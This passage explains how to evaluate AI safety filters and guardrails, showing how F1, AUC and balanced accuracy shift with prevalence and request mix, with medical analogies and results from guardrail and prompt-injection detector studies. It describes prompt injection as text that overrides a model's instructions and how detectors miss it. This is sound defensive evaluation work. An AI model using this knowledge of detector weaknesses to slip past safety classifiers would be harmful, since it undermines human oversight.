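Baygin and colleagues measured the changes over a wider range of prevalence, for a classifier with a fixed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. As prevalence fell from 50% to 0.1%, F1 dropped from 0.842 to 0.016 and MCC from 0.704 to 0.074, while accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900. MCC depends less on prevalence than F1 does, but it still fell by nearly 90%. Accuracy changed least only because the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were close.

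Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC for judging a classifier on one dataset, because a high value guarantees that sensitivity, specificity, precision and the share of passes that are correct are all high. But they warn against comparing values from datasets with different prevalences. In their example, classifier A has 70% sensitivity and specificity and scores 0.4 on a dataset where half the cases are positive. Classifier B has 80% for both but scores 0.3 on a dataset where 5% of cases are positive, even though it would score higher than A if both were tested on either dataset.

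The same thing can happen to a single model. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of a model that predicts a chemical's activity from its structure. Leaving out the compounds the model wasn't suited to judge raised its sensitivity from 68% to 71% and its specificity from 85% to 89%. But it also raised prevalence from 60% to 90%, and MCC fell from 0.520 to 0.377.

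A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity across all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. The area under it (AUC-PR, or average precision in a common stepwise version) summarises the curve. Precision at every point still depends on prevalence, so the area has the same problem as F1. Baygin and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then repeated each negative score 99 times to lower prevalence to 1%. Average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, while AUC-ROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, stayed at 0.866.

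The baseline for average precision also changes with prevalence, because a random ranking scores close to the prevalence. The classifier's average precision was less than twice the baseline at 50% prevalence and more than 30 times the baseline at 1%. A reader who doesn't know the prevalence could easily mistake the lower score for a worse ranking.

Averaging F1 over both classes doesn't solve the problem either. *Macro-F1* is the mean of the F1 for harmful requests and the F1 for harmless ones, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, points out that both scores depend on prevalence. When harm is rare, the F1 for harmless requests is close to 1 for almost any reasonable filter. Filter X's macro-F1 is 0.71 among general users, where its ordinary F1 is 0.42, and 0.94 among specialists.

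### When F1 is usable, and how to recompute it

Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, treat F1's omission of true negatives as a property that suits some problems. F1 comes from information retrieval, where a search correctly leaves out a vast number of irrelevant documents that should not inflate the score. In their view, the common mistake is to apply a measure widely without considering the special features of the problem it came from.

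When harm is rare, the many harmless requests that a safety filter correctly lets through inflate its accuracy, just as correctly excluded documents do for a search. F1 can be used to choose between two filters for one population if both run on the same test set and harm is about as prevalent in that set as in the population. The person choosing should also check that 2/F1 is roughly the number of extra flags they would accept to catch one more harmful request.

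*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing populations by recomputing each one's score at a common reference prevalence, π₀. In the F1 formula, (1 − π₀)/π₀ replaces (1 − π)/π, where π is the population's own prevalence. Someone who has only the counts can multiply the false positives by π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)) and then use the ordinary formula.

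In a million specialist requests, filter X produces 40,000 true positives, 10,000 misses and 950 false positives. Using the general users' prevalence as the reference gives a multiplier of about 105, which raises the 950 false positives to 99,950. X's F1 then falls from 0.88 to 0.42, exactly its score among general users. The recomputed scores correctly show that X works equally well for both groups.

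Siblini and colleagues also checked their method on credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. The recomputed areas under the precision-recall curve were very close to those they got by randomly discarding transactions until the data reached the reference prevalence. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a more recent paper on language models, uses the same version of F1 and proves that this version doesn't depend on the test set's prevalence.

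Recomputing F1 at a shared reference prevalence removes the effect of prevalence, so any remaining difference between two groups must come from the filter's error rates or from chance. The score doesn't show which error rate differs, and the ranking can depend on the reference chosen. Filter Y scores higher than filter X at a reference prevalence of 50%, but lower at 0.05%. If a single filter had X's error rates in one group and Y's in another, the reference would determine which group it seemed to serve better.

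Guesné and colleagues recommend a reference prevalence of 50% for comparing models. Siblini and colleagues advise staying close to the real prevalence, because the reference sets the relative weight of false positives and can change which classifier ranks first. Siblini and colleagues' advice is better for rare harm, because moving general users' results to a 50% reference divides the number of false positives by 1,999, which hides most of the false alarms that reviewers would have to handle.

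A low reference prevalence magnifies small errors in the measured false positive rate. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 harmless prompts and filter X wrongly flags one of them, which matches its true false positive rate of 0.1%. With a measured sensitivity of 80%, its recomputed F1 for general users is 0.42. It would be 0.89 with no false positives and 0.28 with two. A difference of one or two prompts can therefore change the score more than a real difference between filters would.

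### Guardrail papers in 2026

Papers on guardrails, or safety filters, still present F1 as their main result. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) highlights a 22% improvement in average F1 for its system, EVOLVE. It also compares F1 scores across benchmarks. An older guardrail, ShieldAgent, scored 0.83 on R-Judge but 0.18 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The researchers attribute such drops to fixed defences that don't adapt to new risks.

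Prevalence alone probably can't explain a drop that large. If ShieldAgent caught 85% of unsafe cases on both benchmarks and its false positive rate stayed the same, F1 would fall that far only if about 3% of the AgentHarm cases were unsafe. That would be surprising for a benchmark built around harmful tasks, so ShieldAgent's error rates probably got worse. But F1 doesn't show whether it missed more unsafe cases, raised more false alarms or both.

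Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guardrail models on users' prompts, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and final answers. They call F1 "a reliable indicator" of correct safety judgments. The average F1 scores were 75.8% for prompts, 66.3% for reasoning and 70.5% for answers, and they conclude that reasoning is the hardest to judge. But the shares of unsafe content also differ, at 57%, 46% and 45%. At those shares, a filter with no skill that flagged everything would score 73%, 63% and 62%, so its score would also drop by ten points between prompts and reasoning.

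For the strongest models, most of the F1 gap between prompts and reasoning reflects a real difference in error rates. The best model on prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Given these published rates, its F1 of 91.2% implies that about 53% of the scored prompts were unsafe, slightly less than in the full set. At the 46% prevalence of the reasoning texts, the same error rates would give an F1 of 89.9%, compared with 84.3% for the best model on reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard-8B.

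The weaker models' scores are harder to interpret, because five of the 18 models had a lower F1 on prompts than they would have had by flagging every prompt, even at the lower prevalence of 53%. Wu and colleagues also report that 17 of the 18 models had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones, and conclude that guardrails generally work better on Chinese. A larger share of unsafe prompts in the Chinese set would also raise its scores, so F1 alone can't show whether guardrails work better on Chinese.

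A high F1 on a benchmark like this is a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. If PolyGuard-8B had the same error rates on prompts from the general users in the running example, it would raise about 200 false alarms for every harmful prompt it caught, and its F1 would fall from 0.91 to about 0.01.

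## Comparing error rates among harmful and harmless requests separately

F1 and precision mix harmful and harmless requests, while sensitivity and the false positive rate keep them apart. If a population sends k times as many harmful requests of the same kind as before, the filter catches k times as many and also misses k times as many, so the k cancels:

sensitivity = kTP / (kTP + kFN) = TP / (TP + FN)

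The same reasoning applies to the false positive rate. The condition "of the same kind" is essential, because a group whose requests are harder to judge can have different error rates regardless of prevalence.

Neither rate alone shows how good a filter is. A filter that flags 95% of all requests at random has a sensitivity of 95%, the same as filter Y, but its false positive rate is also 95%, compared with Y's 1%. If one filter has both a higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate than another, it is better at any prevalence and however the two kinds of error are weighted. The two rates don't settle the choice between X and Y, because Y catches more harmful requests and X raises fewer false alarms.

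Sensitivity and the false positive rate should also both come from the threshold in use. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so each rate either rises or stays the same. A developer who reports sensitivity at a low threshold and the false positive rate at a high one is reporting a combination that no single threshold achieves.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the filter flags everything. Random scores produce a diagonal line, where the two rates are equal.

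The area under this curve (AUC) is the score introduced earlier as AUC-ROC. With ties counting as half, it is:

AUC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ × P(equal scores)

Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so the AUC is 0.92. If each harmless request appeared ten times, the harmful request would score higher in 110 of 120 pairs, and the AUC would be the same.

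### Balanced accuracy and its hidden exchange rate

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two rates of correct decisions:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Balanced accuracy is 0.90 for filter X and 0.97 for filter Y in both groups. AUC has the same value if a filter returns only a flag and no score. Yet in a million requests from general users, Y wrongly blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, ten times as many as X, and catches only 75 more harmful ones.

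Balanced accuracy weights a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity equally. In a million general requests, a point of sensitivity represents 5 harmful requests and a point of specificity represents 9,995 harmless ones. Choosing a filter by balanced accuracy therefore means accepting up to 1,999 extra false alarms to catch one more harmful request. Among specialists, the limit is 19. The limit is the ratio of harmless to harmful requests, so it changes between groups even when the score stays the same.

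Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the equivalent point that choosing the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity implicitly assumes that the best threshold equals the prevalence. For general users, that would mean blocking any request with more than a 0.05% chance of being harmful. The assumption can also make the threshold too high, as in their example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In their data 49% of the tumours were malignant, but clinicians put the threshold for more extensive surgery between 5% and 40%.

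### The case for AUC

AUC has an advantage when test sets differ in prevalence. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, started with records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 45% of whom had reoffended. Li repeatedly removed 30 people from one class and added 30 to the other, producing 156 data sets with prevalences from 8% to 83%. On each data set, Li ranked five machine learning models and a random guesser by a range of metrics, then calculated the variance of each model's rank across the data sets, where lower variance means a steadier ranking.

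| Score | Variance in rank, lowest to highest among the five models |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.11 to 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.59 to 1.25 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 to 1.31 |
| F1 | 1.26 to 2.21 |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 to 3.73 |

The fixed cutoff of 0.5 caused sensitivity's poor result, so the result doesn't contradict the arithmetic. Each model was trained and tested on cases from the same data set. Models trained on data with few reoffenders gave lower probabilities, so fewer people passed the cutoff, and sensitivity fell almost to zero at the lowest prevalence. AUC was unaffected because it doesn't use a cutoff. The simulation therefore gives as much reason to be wary of keeping a 0.5 cutoff on a retrained model as it does to use AUC. It also used only one source of data, and its lowest prevalence is 160 times that of the general users in the running example.

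Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUC correctly measures how well the scores separate the two classes even when positive cases are rare, contrary to the common complaint that it is misleading in such cases. They recommend reporting it alongside calibration and a cost-weighted score, but add that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't reveal poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC of 0.91 unchanged, but doctors who followed the new numbers would advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive surgery. A safety filter with its scores divided by 100 would also keep its AUC, but it would never flag anything at a threshold of 0.5.

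AUC can distort a comparison between groups by favouring the one with less trustworthy scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined predictions of which hospital patients would die. AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, even though the predicted probabilities were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. The sample was too small to generalise from, so the result is best read as an illustration.

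AUC also gives most of its weight to thresholds that nobody would use. The part of the curve with a false positive rate below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A filter that caught no harmful requests at false positive rates below 1%, and all of them from 1% up, would have an AUC of 0.99. A filter that caught 80% of harmful requests with no false positives, and ranked the remaining requests at random, would have an AUC of 0.90. For general users, the second filter is far more useful.

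A less obvious problem is that AUC has prevalences built into it. Flores and colleagues show that the AUC of a calibrated classifier is its accuracy averaged over a range of prevalences, with the threshold adjusted to suit each one. The range comes from the classifier's own scores. On test data in which half the requests are harmful, a request with a calibrated score of t adds the accuracy at a prevalence of 1 − t to the average:

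AUC = average, over all scores t, of accuracy at prevalence 1 − t

(The published theorem has an extra factor of one half on the right. That must be a slip, because it would give a perfect classifier an AUC of 0.5.)

If, for example, filters X and Y return only a flag or a pass, each has two scores. When half the requests are harmful, a request that X flags has a 99.88% probability of being harmful, and one that it passes has a 16.7% probability. X's AUC of 0.90 is therefore a weighted average of its accuracy at two prevalences, 0.12% (weight 40%) and 83% (weight 60%). Y's AUC of 0.97 is a weighted average of its accuracy at 1.0% (weight 48%) and 95% (weight 52%). None of these four prevalences matches that of general users (0.05%) or specialists (5%), and the two AUCs average over different prevalences.

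### Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate

A tester can instead set a limit on the share of harmless requests that a filter may wrongly flag, then compare filters' sensitivities at that limit. For a limit of 1%, the tester sets the score threshold so that at most 1% of harmless test requests lie above it, then measures the share of harmful requests above it. This sensitivity doesn't depend on prevalence because it is one point on the ROC curve. The limit has to be low when harm is rare, because each percentage point of false positive rate adds about 10,000 false alarms per million general requests, or 20 for every harmful request in that traffic.

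This score can reverse a conclusion based on accuracy or AUC, as Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found when they used language models as safety classifiers. Each model judged nine sets of prompts and answers in two ways, either giving its verdict immediately or writing out its reasoning first. The score was the probability that the model assigned to the verdict "Unsafe" rather than "Safe". These are the averages for one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B:

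| Score | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Sensitivity at 3% | 44.9% | 54.4% |
| Sensitivity at 5% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Sensitivity at 15% | 78.1% | 78.1% |

Reasoning slightly improves accuracy and AUC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the model misses a third of the harmful content it would catch without reasoning.

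The effect was larger for a version of Llama-3-8B that the researchers had trained for safety classification. Reasoning raised its accuracy from about 77% to 81% but cut its sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. With reasoning and the default threshold of 0.5, the model caught 76.9% of harmful content and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless content. A reader who saw only the 76.9% figure could not tell how little harmful content the model catches when false positives are limited to 1%.

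The researchers attribute the loss to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed most scores towards 0 or 1, including those of items the model got wrong. In one example, the model's probability that a safe input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Raising the threshold removes low-confidence flags, but it can't remove a false alarm that scores as high as the highest-scoring correct flags without removing those too.

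Reasoning didn't always have these effects. Without the extra training, Llama-3-8B was less accurate with reasoning than without it. In a separate task, checking whether answers were faithful to a source text, reasoning raised another model's sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B's sensitivity rose from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the scores from the two modes raised it further, to 79.2%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

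Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate also depends on the kind of score used. When Chegini and colleagues tested QwQ-32B without reasoning at a 1% false positive rate, its average sensitivity was 30.6% using the probability of the verdict, but 10.0% when they asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. With stated confidence, sensitivity was zero on several test sets. They suggest that stated confidence takes too few distinct values to set a threshold finely. For example, if 3% of harmless requests share the top score, the filter can keep its false positive rate at or below 1% only by flagging nothing.

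### Prompt-injection detectors at 1%, 5% and 10%

The best filter can also change with the limit. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors of prompt injection, which is text an attacker writes to override a model's instructions. They trained most of the detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on three outside collections. The first paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The second paired injections with harmless prompts chosen to look like attacks, such as those containing the words "ignore" or "system". The third was Qualifire, a larger standard benchmark of injections.

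For each collection, the table shows the detector with the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts) and another that did better under a strict limit. TF-IDF is a simple method based on word frequencies, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models, and "rules" are hand-written patterns typical of injections.

| Test collection | Detector | Macro-F1 | Sensitivity at 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
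|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and ordinary | DeBERTa | 0.75 | 34% | 52% | 59% |
| Harmful and ordinary | RoBERTa with rules | 0.75 | 46% | 59% | 63% |
| Attack look-alikes | TF-IDF | 0.81 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| Attack look-alikes | DeBERTa | 0.73 | 35% | 60% | 64% |
| Qualifire | Text embeddings with rules | 0.73 | 6% | 24% | 41% |
| Qualifire | RoBERTa with rules | 0.64 | 12% | 31% | 48% |

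On the look-alike collection, DeBERTa is ahead at the 1% and 5% limits but the word-frequency method is ahead at 10%, so the better detector depends on the limit chosen. At the 5% limit, LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, caught 33% of the Qualifire attacks but only 0.3% of the attacks in the look-alike collection.

The figures at 1% are imprecise because they depend on so few prompts. The first two collections contain 384 and 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows three false alarms in either. Qualifire contains 1,993, so the limit allows 19. When Akinrele and Gowda repeated the training with three different samples, DeBERTa's sensitivity at 1% on the look-alikes had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, which is larger than its lead over TF-IDF.

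These sensitivities also come from each test collection's own ROC curve, so the test labels determined the threshold. A developer has to set the threshold before new traffic arrives, and the false positive rate on that traffic may be well above 1%.

### Whether a 1% limit is strict enough

Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimum levels of sensitivity or specificity in medicine, because whether a minimum such as 90% sensitivity makes sense depends on the specificity that comes with it and on the prevalence. The same objection applies to a 1% limit on false positives. The table shows the highest precision a filter could reach at each limit if it caught every harmful request.

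| False positive rate | Highest precision, general users | Highest precision, specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 51% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 83% | 99.8% |

A 1% limit on the false positive rate can be reasonable for specialists. For general users, it means about 20 false alarms per harmful request caught, even if the filter misses nothing. At the sensitivities that Chegini and colleagues measured for the specially trained Llama model, there would be about 50 false alarms per catch when the model doesn't reason and 145 when it does. That might be tolerable in a first stage that takes little compute and passes its flags to a better classifier, but not in a filter that blocks requests or sends them to human reviewers. Some deployed filters are far stricter. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05% of production traffic,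 so its false positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 0.05%.

A better limit starts from what the operator can accept. Someone willing to have at most k false alarms for each harmful request caught needs:

false positive rate ≤ k × sensitivity / odds against harm

With k = 10 and a sensitivity of 80%, the limit on the false positive rate is 0.4% for general users and 42% for specialists. Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on prevalence, but the choice of which rate to use does. A filter's sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate can't replace a measurement at 0.1%, because two filters' ROC curves can cross between those rates.

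### One threshold at two points on the curve

The same threshold can produce different error rates in two groups even if the filter separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in both. Suppose a filter flags 80% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones from general users, but 95% and 1% from specialists at the same threshold. It seems better at catching harm among specialists and worse at avoiding flags on their harmless requests.

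Suppose that harmful and harmless requests in each group have scores that follow bell curves of equal spread. The two pairs of error rates then lie on almost the same ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.997 for general users and 0.998 for specialists. If the developer lowered the threshold for general users until their false positive rate was also 1%, sensitivity would rise from 80% to 94.6%, close to the specialists' 95%. The filter separates harmful from harmless requests about equally well in both groups, but it gives higher scores to both kinds of request when they come from specialists. This could happen if specialists' ordinary work uses the same vocabulary as forbidden requests.

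Comparing the groups at the deployed threshold shows what users experience. Here, specialists get ten times as many wrong flags per harmless request. Comparing them at matched false positive rates shows whether the threshold is the cause. Without this second comparison, a developer might retrain the filter when changing the threshold for one group would have been enough. A developer who made only the second comparison might report that the filter works equally well for everyone, even though it still blocks specialists' harmless requests far more often.

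## Checking whether error rates shift with the kind of requests a group makes

A filter's false positive rate is an average over all of a group's harmless requests, and some of those are much harder to judge than others. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of ordinary harmless requests, such as questions about recipes, and 20% of borderline ones, such as questions about how a known computer virus spreads. If 2% of general users' harmless requests are borderline, their false positive rate is:

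0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.9%

If 40% of specialists' harmless requests are borderline, theirs is:

0.60 × 0.5% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.3%

The filter treats each kind of request the same way in both groups, but its error rate is nine times as high for specialists. The difference comes from case mix, which is the mixture of easy and borderline requests in a population. Medical researchers call this change in error rates the spectrum effect.

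Sensitivity can shift in the same way. A filter that catches 99% of blatant harmful requests and 60% of disguised ones has a sensitivity of 95% for a group that disguises one in ten of its harmful requests, and 76% for a group that disguises six in ten.

Bayes' rule can't correct for a difference in error rates between groups, because it takes those rates as inputs. Suppose the filter catches 95% of harmful requests in both groups. A developer who measures its false positive rate on general users and assumes the same rate for specialists will predict a precision of 85% on specialist traffic. The true precision is 38%, because the filter produces about 79,000 false alarms per million specialist requests instead of the predicted 8,500.

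### Why errors gather near the dividing line

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many medical tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One reason was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of ill and healthy people, which made them look more accurate than they were. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

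Many illnesses are a matter of degree, so a test's sensitivity depends on how many of the ill people are only just ill. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5, someone whose true level is 7.1 has a 42% chance of a reading below the cut-off, but for someone at 9.0 the chance is about 1 in 30,000. Harm under a policy is often a matter of degree too, and a filter is most likely to misjudge requests close to the policy's threshold.

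Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with a population whose true values follow a bell curve. They kept the cut-off at 7 and moved the curve up or down to change the prevalence. At a prevalence of 2.3%, the ill people are in the upper tail of the curve, so most of them are just above the cut-off and easy to miss. Most healthy people are well below it, so false alarms are rare. As prevalence rose towards 50%, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, each by about 30 percentage points, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

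In a second simulation, the population's distribution had two humps, with most ill people well above the cut-off and most healthy people well below it. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% for the single bell curve. Per 1,000 people, there were 4 missed cases instead of 30 and 8 false alarms instead of 40. Prevalence alone is therefore not enough to predict the error rates.

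Researchers can create two humps by accident if they recruit ill and healthy people from different places. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a doctor who reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The first report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The second tested people in the general population, where sensitivity was 72% and specificity was 92%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, so the pre-test odds are 1 to 9.

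| Report | Likelihood ratio | Chance of infection after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Two hospital clinics | 0.97 / 0.03 = 32 | 78% |
| General population | 0.72 / 0.08 = 9 | 50% |

The doctor uses the same prevalence in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the kind of people studied in each report. A filter benchmark that combines blatant attacks with everyday questions resembles the study of two clinics, and will probably understate the error rates on real traffic.

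### How large the effect is in medicine

The effect is common but not universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, which found that sensitivity or specificity changed significantly with prevalence in about a third of them. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. In a meta-analysis of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, the estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, while sensitivity rose from 69% to 98%. In the other two thirds of the meta-analyses, the error rates may have been stable, or there may have been too few studies to detect a change.

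Prevalence can't cause these changes, so something else must change with it, such as which patients doctors refer or what the person reading the test already knows. Elie and Coste (2008) partly separated these causes in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. They analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women, some attending routine screening and others referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear. Pathologists read each smear once in the normal way and again without knowing the woman's history.

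| Reading and setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reading, screening | 70% | 94% | 12.3 |
| Normal reading, referral clinic | 93% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Blind reading, screening | 75% | 92% | 9.0 |
| Blind reading, referral clinic | 89% | 77% | 3.9 |

Blind reading cut the gap in specificity from 34 points to 15. Some of that improvement may have come from extra care, because two pathologists did the blind reading and had to settle any disagreements. Still, pathologists who knew about an earlier abnormal smear were probably more inclined to call the next one abnormal. The same could happen with a safety filter whose input includes a system prompt describing the product as a security testing tool, or with a human labeller who knows which product a request came from.

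Case mix can also change when prevalence hardly does. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) studied patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. Pathologists looked for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach tissue under a microscope, and a genetic test served as the reference. The genetic test found the infection in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambican ones. The same pathologists examined the samples from both countries, but they detected 100 of the 104 Portuguese infections (96%) and only 63 of the 95 Mozambican ones (66%).

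The likely reason is that more of the Mozambican infections were mild. Among the infections that both methods detected, 21% were mild in Mozambique and 5% in Portugal. Anyone using only the microscope would have concluded that the infection was a third less common in Mozambique. A low flag rate can mislead a filter's operator in the same way if one group's harmful requests are subtler than another's.

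### Hard and easy harmless prompts

Tests show that a safety filter's error rates can depend heavily on how difficult the harmless requests are. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, ran three guardrails on 100 harmful prompts, 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 hard harmless prompts from a collection designed to provoke false alarms.

| Guardrail | Harmful, blocked | Hard harmless, blocked | Ordinary harmless, blocked |
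|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 76 | 14 |

WildGuard's false positive rate was six times as high on the hard prompts as on the ordinary ones. If the hard prompts are typical of borderline requests, WildGuard would wrongly block 14% of harmless requests from a group with 2% borderline requests, and 39% from a group with 40% borderline requests. Zhang and colleagues also sent the prompts as images to GuardReasoner-VL. It blocked 81 of the hard prompts and 11 of the ordinary ones, much as it had with text, so difficulty affected its false positive rate far more than format did.

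These figures are too rough to use as forecasts. Each comes from only 100 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues describe the hard set as a worst case that doesn't represent deployment.

The gap can be wide even without deliberately hard prompts. *PGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba, treats queries from two sources as benign and tests the filter Qwen3Guard-Gen on them. The filter flagged 0.43% of queries from Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and 13.02% of those from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The second rate is about thirty times the first, but some of the WildChat flags may have been correct, because real users sometimes make harmful requests.

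Which filter raises fewer false alarms also depends on the kind of hard request a group sends. XSTest and OR-Bench both contain harmless prompts that look harmful, but *PGuard* reports opposite rankings for two filters on them. WildGuard wrongly flagged 1.07% of the XSTest prompts and 8.64% of the OR-Bench prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard wrongly flagged 7.65% and 0.30%, respectively.

The shift is sometimes small. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary harmless prompts (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench (2.2%), a difference that could be due to chance. A developer has to measure the shift for each filter because its size can't safely be assumed.

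### The same sentence about seven groups

Differences in the kinds of requests groups make can look like bias. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models as hate speech classifiers on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences about seven groups, including women, Muslims and Black people. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group.

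However, the sentences differed between groups. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, for only some groups. Sentences with these slurs accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives on statements about Black people.

To remove such differences, Wang and Song used 421 sentence templates in which only the name of the group changes. For each template, they took a model's error for one group (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and subtracted its average error on the same sentence about the other six groups. Averaging over the templates gives the excess error:

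excess error for a group = average of (error for that group − mean error for the other six)

GLM's excess error for harmless statements about Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Some bias may therefore remain, but the test used only 96 harmless templates, so the excess amounts to three or four errors.

Gaps in missed hate persisted under the same control, so case mix can't explain them. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 Preview classified a sentence about not being able to stand "women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

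Telling the models that sex is a protected characteristic didn't solve the problem. The excess fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 Preview and 2.6 for DeepSeek Flash, but both drops could be due to chance. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, so an overall score would have hidden the gap. The sentences come from a test suite, though, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in real posts.

A developer can run a similar test on groups of users by sending identical requests through the general product and the specialist one. If the verdicts differ, the filter is reacting to something other than the request, such as the system prompt or the earlier conversation.

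### Sorting requests and standardising the mix

Testing a filter on identical requests in two settings shows how it treats the same text in each, but not how much case mix contributes to a gap in real traffic. To measure that, the developer can sample labelled requests from each group and sort them into strata by topic and difficulty. Harmless requests need separate strata from harmful ones, so that the developer can compare false positive rates on the harmless requests and sensitivities on the harmful ones.

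The people sorting requests should not know which group a request came from or how the filter scored it. If they know the group, they may judge specialists' requests more harshly, as the pathologists seem to have done with referred patients. Using the filter's score to define difficulty would be circular. If the filter scores specialists' ordinary requests too high, its mistakes would fall in the borderline stratum and seem to result from difficult requests.

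The next step is to compare the groups within each stratum. Suppose the filter from the start of this section in fact blocks specialists' borderline requests more often than general users':

| Harmless requests | General users: share | General users: blocked | Specialists: share | Specialists: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Borderline | 2% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
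| All | 100% | 0.9% | 100% | 12.3% |

The filter's error rates are the same for both groups on ordinary requests, but higher for specialists on borderline ones. The filter might treat specialists differently, or their borderline requests might be closer to the line than general users' are. Dividing the borderline stratum more finely would help tell which, but it would leave fewer requests in each stratum. Even with 100 borderline requests per group, a gap between error rates of 20% and 30% could be due to chance.

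To summarise the strata in one number per group, the developer can standardise both groups to a common mix:

standardised false positive rate = sum over strata of (share in the common mix × the group's false positive rate in that stratum)

The result depends on the mix chosen:

| Common mix | General users | Specialists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users' mix (2% borderline) | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2 points |
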